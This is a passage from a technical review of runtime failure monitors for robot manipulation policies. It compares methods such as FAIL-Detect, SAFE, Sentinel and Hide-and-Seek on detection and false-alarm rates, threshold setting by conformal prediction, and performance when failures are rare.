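The case for epistemic uncertainty is stronger during training, because a failure forecast doesn't show which untried action might work. If all of a submersible's early dives have failed, a monitor trained on them may predict failure everywhere. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty would still distinguish the turns the submersible has tried from those it hasn't.

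Failure forecasts are also an imperfect guide to which data to collect, because they include aleatoric uncertainty. If a greasy mug slips half the time for reasons no sensor can detect, a well-calibrated monitor should predict a 50% chance of failure even after thousands of attempts. Ensemble disagreement, which helped Römer and colleagues choose demonstrations, is a better guide. Running an ensemble would slow down a working robot, but there is more time for it during training, so a developer could use an ensemble to collect data and a separate monitor to supervise the finished policy.

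A monitor that blocks every unfamiliar action can hinder learning, because the arm never collects the data that would show which of those actions are safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit this excessive caution.

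## How well do independent monitors detect failures?

Since 2024, robotics researchers have built many monitors for imitation policies. Most compute a failure score at every step of a run (one attempt at a task) and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In two comparisons that cover both missed failures and false alarms, the monitors caught roughly 55% to 95% of failures and raised false alarms in 8% to 46% of successful runs. A monitor with those rates can be useful for a robot that fails often, but most of its alarms would be false for a robot that rarely fails.

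### What a monitor learns from

The easiest monitors to set up need only successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced one called FAIL-Detect. They avoided failure data because failures vary so much. When one simulated policy tried to put a square on a peg, it sometimes never picked the square up, sometimes dropped it and sometimes left it tilted on the peg. On the arm that racks mugs, the best version of FAIL-Detect, called logpZO, would work as follows:

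1. Input: at each decision, the monitor takes the two latest observations, which consist of image features and the position of the arm.
2. Score: a network that has learned from successful demonstrations turns these observations into a vector of noise. Familiar observations become ordinary Gaussian noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to land further from zero. The score is the squared length of the vector. With 100 components, familiar observations should score about 100 and rarely above 140.
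3. Threshold: engineers record the scores during a separate set of successful runs. The threshold at each step is the average score at that step plus a margin set by conformal prediction.
4. Alarm: the first time the score exceeds the threshold, the robot stops or calls a person.

FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), also learns from successful runs. It uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar the observations are, and sums this over several steps because recent policies can often handle briefly unfamiliar observations. It combines this sum with the entropy of the policy's planned actions.

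Other monitors learn from labelled failures. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the features in a generalist policy's last layer. People label each run as a success or a failure but don't have to mark when it went wrong. One version produces a number between 0 and 1 at every step and adds these up into a running failure score. It takes less than a millisecond per decision.

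A monitor can also use a second large model. Sentinel, described in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), runs two detectors in parallel. The policy plans several movements, executes a few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. The first detector compares the overlapping parts, where large differences suggest erratic behaviour. The second is a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress, which helps when a robot moves smoothly but achieves nothing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the approach as needing neither failure data nor task-specific supervision.

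| Monitor | What engineers supply | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successful runs | Image features and robot position |
| FIPER | Successful runs | The policy's image features and planned actions |
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs | The policy's last-layer features |
| Sentinel, consistency | Successful runs for the threshold | The policy's overlapping plans |
| Sentinel, progress | A vision-language model | Images of the task |

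Most of these monitors are only partly independent. They have their own objective and can stop the robot, but they rely on features that the policy also uses. If those features represent a wine glass as a mug, the monitor's input contains the same error. Only the vision-language model processes the scene separately. Detection rates already reflect these shared errors because researchers measure the rates on the policy's own failures, but they cover only the kinds of failure that occurred in the tests.

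### Setting the threshold

Suppose engineers have 50 successful runs of the mug task and want false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. In the simplest version of conformal prediction, they take the highest score from each run and sort the 50 numbers. The threshold is the score at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of runs, α is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, give the rule in this form. Here 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

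If a new successful run resembles the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs, so the engineers don't have enough data for a 5% target.

The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the engineers might have recorded. The true false-alarm rate would be above 5% for about 28% of those sets and above 10% for about 3%.

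FAIL-Detect and SAFE use thresholds that change during the run, because a normal event such as closing the gripper may raise the score. Their bound on false alarms still applies to the whole run, which matters because a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 50 independent steps would interrupt 92% of successful runs.

The bound does not limit missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the same 5% false-alarm target while catching only about 4% of failures. The bound also stops applying when conditions change. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, SAFE exceeded its false-alarm target on three of five benchmarks.

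Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when a real robot started with a crumpled towel or a cloth of a new colour. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most of their methods flagged too many runs, in some cases nearly all the successful ones. Setting the thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but engineers can only do this for changes they know about. Xu and colleagues add that these successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

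### Results on robots

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with and without a camera that shifted by 10 cm during the run. They also tested it on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use the best score for each setting, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower if the score had to be chosen in advance.

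On average, the alarms came before a successful run would have finished. Many coincided with a visible event, such as the gripper losing its hold. An alarm then gives a robot time to pick up a dropped towel but comes too late to save a wine glass. Sentinel's consistency check usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended. It needed 256 sampled plans and 1.45 seconds per decision, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

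Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on three generalist policies and kept some tasks out of its training. They rated each method by the probability that it scores a failed run higher than a successful one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. On unseen simulated tasks, SAFE averaged 0.78. The best measure of distance between features reached 0.74, the variation among ten sampled actions about 0.71, and the probabilities of the policy's action tokens 0.54 to 0.62.

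Failures were much harder to detect on the real robot. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and no method scored above 0.64 on unseen tasks. They suggest that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common.

### What later monitors changed

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object that SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure. A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and fail only when putting it in a bowl, but SAFE learns to associate the good grasp with failure. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same labels with two weaker requirements. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest in a successful run, and the scores in a failed run should be higher after their sharpest jump than before it.

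The table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, with the better version of SAFE.

| Policy and tasks | logpZO | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 54.5% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 68.1% | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, a second simulated benchmark | 67.4% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 66.0% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm in a toy kitchen | 83.7% | 87.8% | 97.2% |

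Hide-and-Seek usually raised its alarm close to the moment when a failure began, as judged by a language model from the videos. Park and colleagues also tried a more independent monitor, a separate vision-language model. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek, perhaps partly because a whole run counted as a failure if a single frame was judged to be one. It was also slower, taking 2.3 seconds per step instead of a thousandth of a second.

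*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the thresholds that become unreliable in new conditions. It adds runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions, both when training SAFE's network and when setting its threshold. Both of its detection measures improved on a real robot. F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, rose from 0.75 to 0.81 with one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 with another.

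But a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.77 with the first policy and 0.73 with the second, beating both SAFE and SAFECAST on the second. Their scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of which nobody would use in practice, so they might do better with a well-chosen threshold. Even so, the comparison shows that an F1 score means little when more than half of the test runs are failures.

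Several groups have also questioned whether an unfamiliar scene means the policy will fail. Römer and colleagues placed fruit or a pan in the background of a real robot's tasks and changed objects and camera angles in simulation. Across all their tests, logpZO raised false alarms in 42% of successful runs, and a detector from FIPER in 46%. Both detectors had responded to something new that didn't make the policy fail.

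In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) give the robot a third option besides acting and abstaining. Before the robot moves, their system compares features of the first image and the instruction with those from earlier successful runs. The robot acts if the features are familiar and abstains if they are very unfamiliar. In between, the policy's own vision-language model describes the scene and adds the description to the instruction. The robot then acts only if the image and expanded instruction together look familiar enough.

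On a small real robot arm, this raised the success rate from 37% to 50% when the scene contained unfamiliar objects. Over 90 runs on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the robot abstained 40 times, and 34 of those abstentions prevented a failure. However, the system decides whether to abstain only once per run, so it would not respond if someone put a wine glass in front of the arm halfway through.

Lyu and colleagues criticise earlier monitors for mostly diagnosing bad actions without helping the robot choose better ones. In SentryVLA, the policy proposes ten actions, and a network predicts how far each one is from what a demonstrator would do. Choosing the closest action raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 56% to 73%. A second component measures how far the policy's internal state is from its states in successful runs, and had a ranking score of 0.91 on a real arm.

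Lyu and colleagues also sent the arm towards the edge of its workspace. Without SentryVLA, the arm's built-in protective stop triggered in all 20 trials. With the monitor running, it halted the arm early in 16 trials and the protective stop triggered in the other four. Every trial was heading for a stop, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. They acknowledge that their monitor may miss failures that begin in familiar-looking states.

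Results in their simulations also varied widely between tasks. On unseen tasks from one set, SentryVLA scored 0.97 and the better version of SAFE scored 0.93. On unseen tasks from two other sets, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.63, so none was much better than guessing.

### When failures are rare

Researchers often test monitors on similar numbers of successes and failures, but a robot that people use every day should fail much less often. Suppose it fails in 2% of runs, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs:

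- 20 fail, and the monitor catches 18 of them
- 980 succeed, and the monitor interrupts 49 of them
- 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real

The next table shows the same calculation for detection rates from Izzo and colleagues, who tested three methods with the same policy. The altered tasks had, for example, different objects, object positions or instructions.

| Method and simulated tasks | Failures caught | False alarms | Real alarms if 2% of runs fail |
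|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO, standard | 55% | 24% | 4% |
| logpZO, altered | 75% | 25% | 6% |
| SAFE, standard | 70% | 18% | 8% |
| SAFE, altered | 90% | 11% | 14% |
| Act, Think or Abstain, standard | 80% | 12% | 12% |
| Act, Think or Abstain, altered | 95% | 8% | 19% |

A stricter threshold would make a larger share of the alarms real, though the monitor would also miss more failures. If a monitor caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms in only 0.5% of successful runs, 79% of its alarms would be real. Engineers would need at least 199 successful runs to set that threshold by conformal prediction, and they would have to collect more whenever the task changed.

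Whether 27% is good enough depends on how disruptive each alarm is. If a person needs a minute to check each one, checking all 67 would take 67 minutes and give them the chance to prevent 18 failures. That seems worthwhile if the failures are broken glasses, but much less so if each alarm stops a production line. People may also begin to ignore alarms when almost three in four are false.

### Games and driverless cars

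In simulated robot tests, a successful run often ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A monitor could therefore detect every failure from elapsed time alone. To account for this, Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task at the point when the shortest one ended.

The same pattern explains why agents in Plaut's CoinRun experiment did better when they asked for help at random throughout a level than when they used ensemble disagreement to decide when to ask. Tests of help-seeking agents should therefore include a simple timer, since a complicated uncertainty estimate may not beat it.

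Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars carry a monitor, an onboard validation layer that checks the trajectories generated by its driving model. Its description doesn't give the layer's detection or false-alarm rates. Waymo's crash statistics cover the whole system, so they can't show how many accidents the layer prevents.

### Monitors against uncertainty in the policy

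Römer and colleagues came closest to an equal comparison. They tested their ensemble's velocity-field disagreement against four other detectors, with all five monitoring the same policies and every threshold set in the same way. The ensemble performed best, followed by logpZO.

The ensemble did better because it raised fewer false alarms, in 19% of successful runs compared with 42% for logpZO. If the averages cover the same runs, logpZO caught more failures, about 70% against 63%. The ensemble also needed a second copy of the policy, which slowed its decisions.

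Römer and colleagues left out SAFE because it needs labelled failures, which can be dangerous and expensive to collect. In the studies that did include monitors trained on failures, those monitors usually beat the policy's own uncertainty estimates. But the estimates came from token probabilities or repeated samples from one model, which mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty. Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because of the computation they require and because random network distillation had done better in earlier work. None of these studies compared an ensemble of policies with a monitor trained on failures.

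Several studies tested logpZO, so the other methods can be roughly compared by how much they beat it. The ensemble beat it by 8 percentage points of balanced accuracy. SAFE beat it by 11 and 14 points in Izzo and colleagues' tests, and Hide-and-Seek beat it by 4 to 29 points on unseen tasks. These results suggest that a monitor would beat an ensemble if engineers could collect enough failures, but that the ensemble may be better if they have only successful runs. However, the tests used different policies and tasks, and the ensemble and Hide-and-Seek figures come from researchers testing their own methods.
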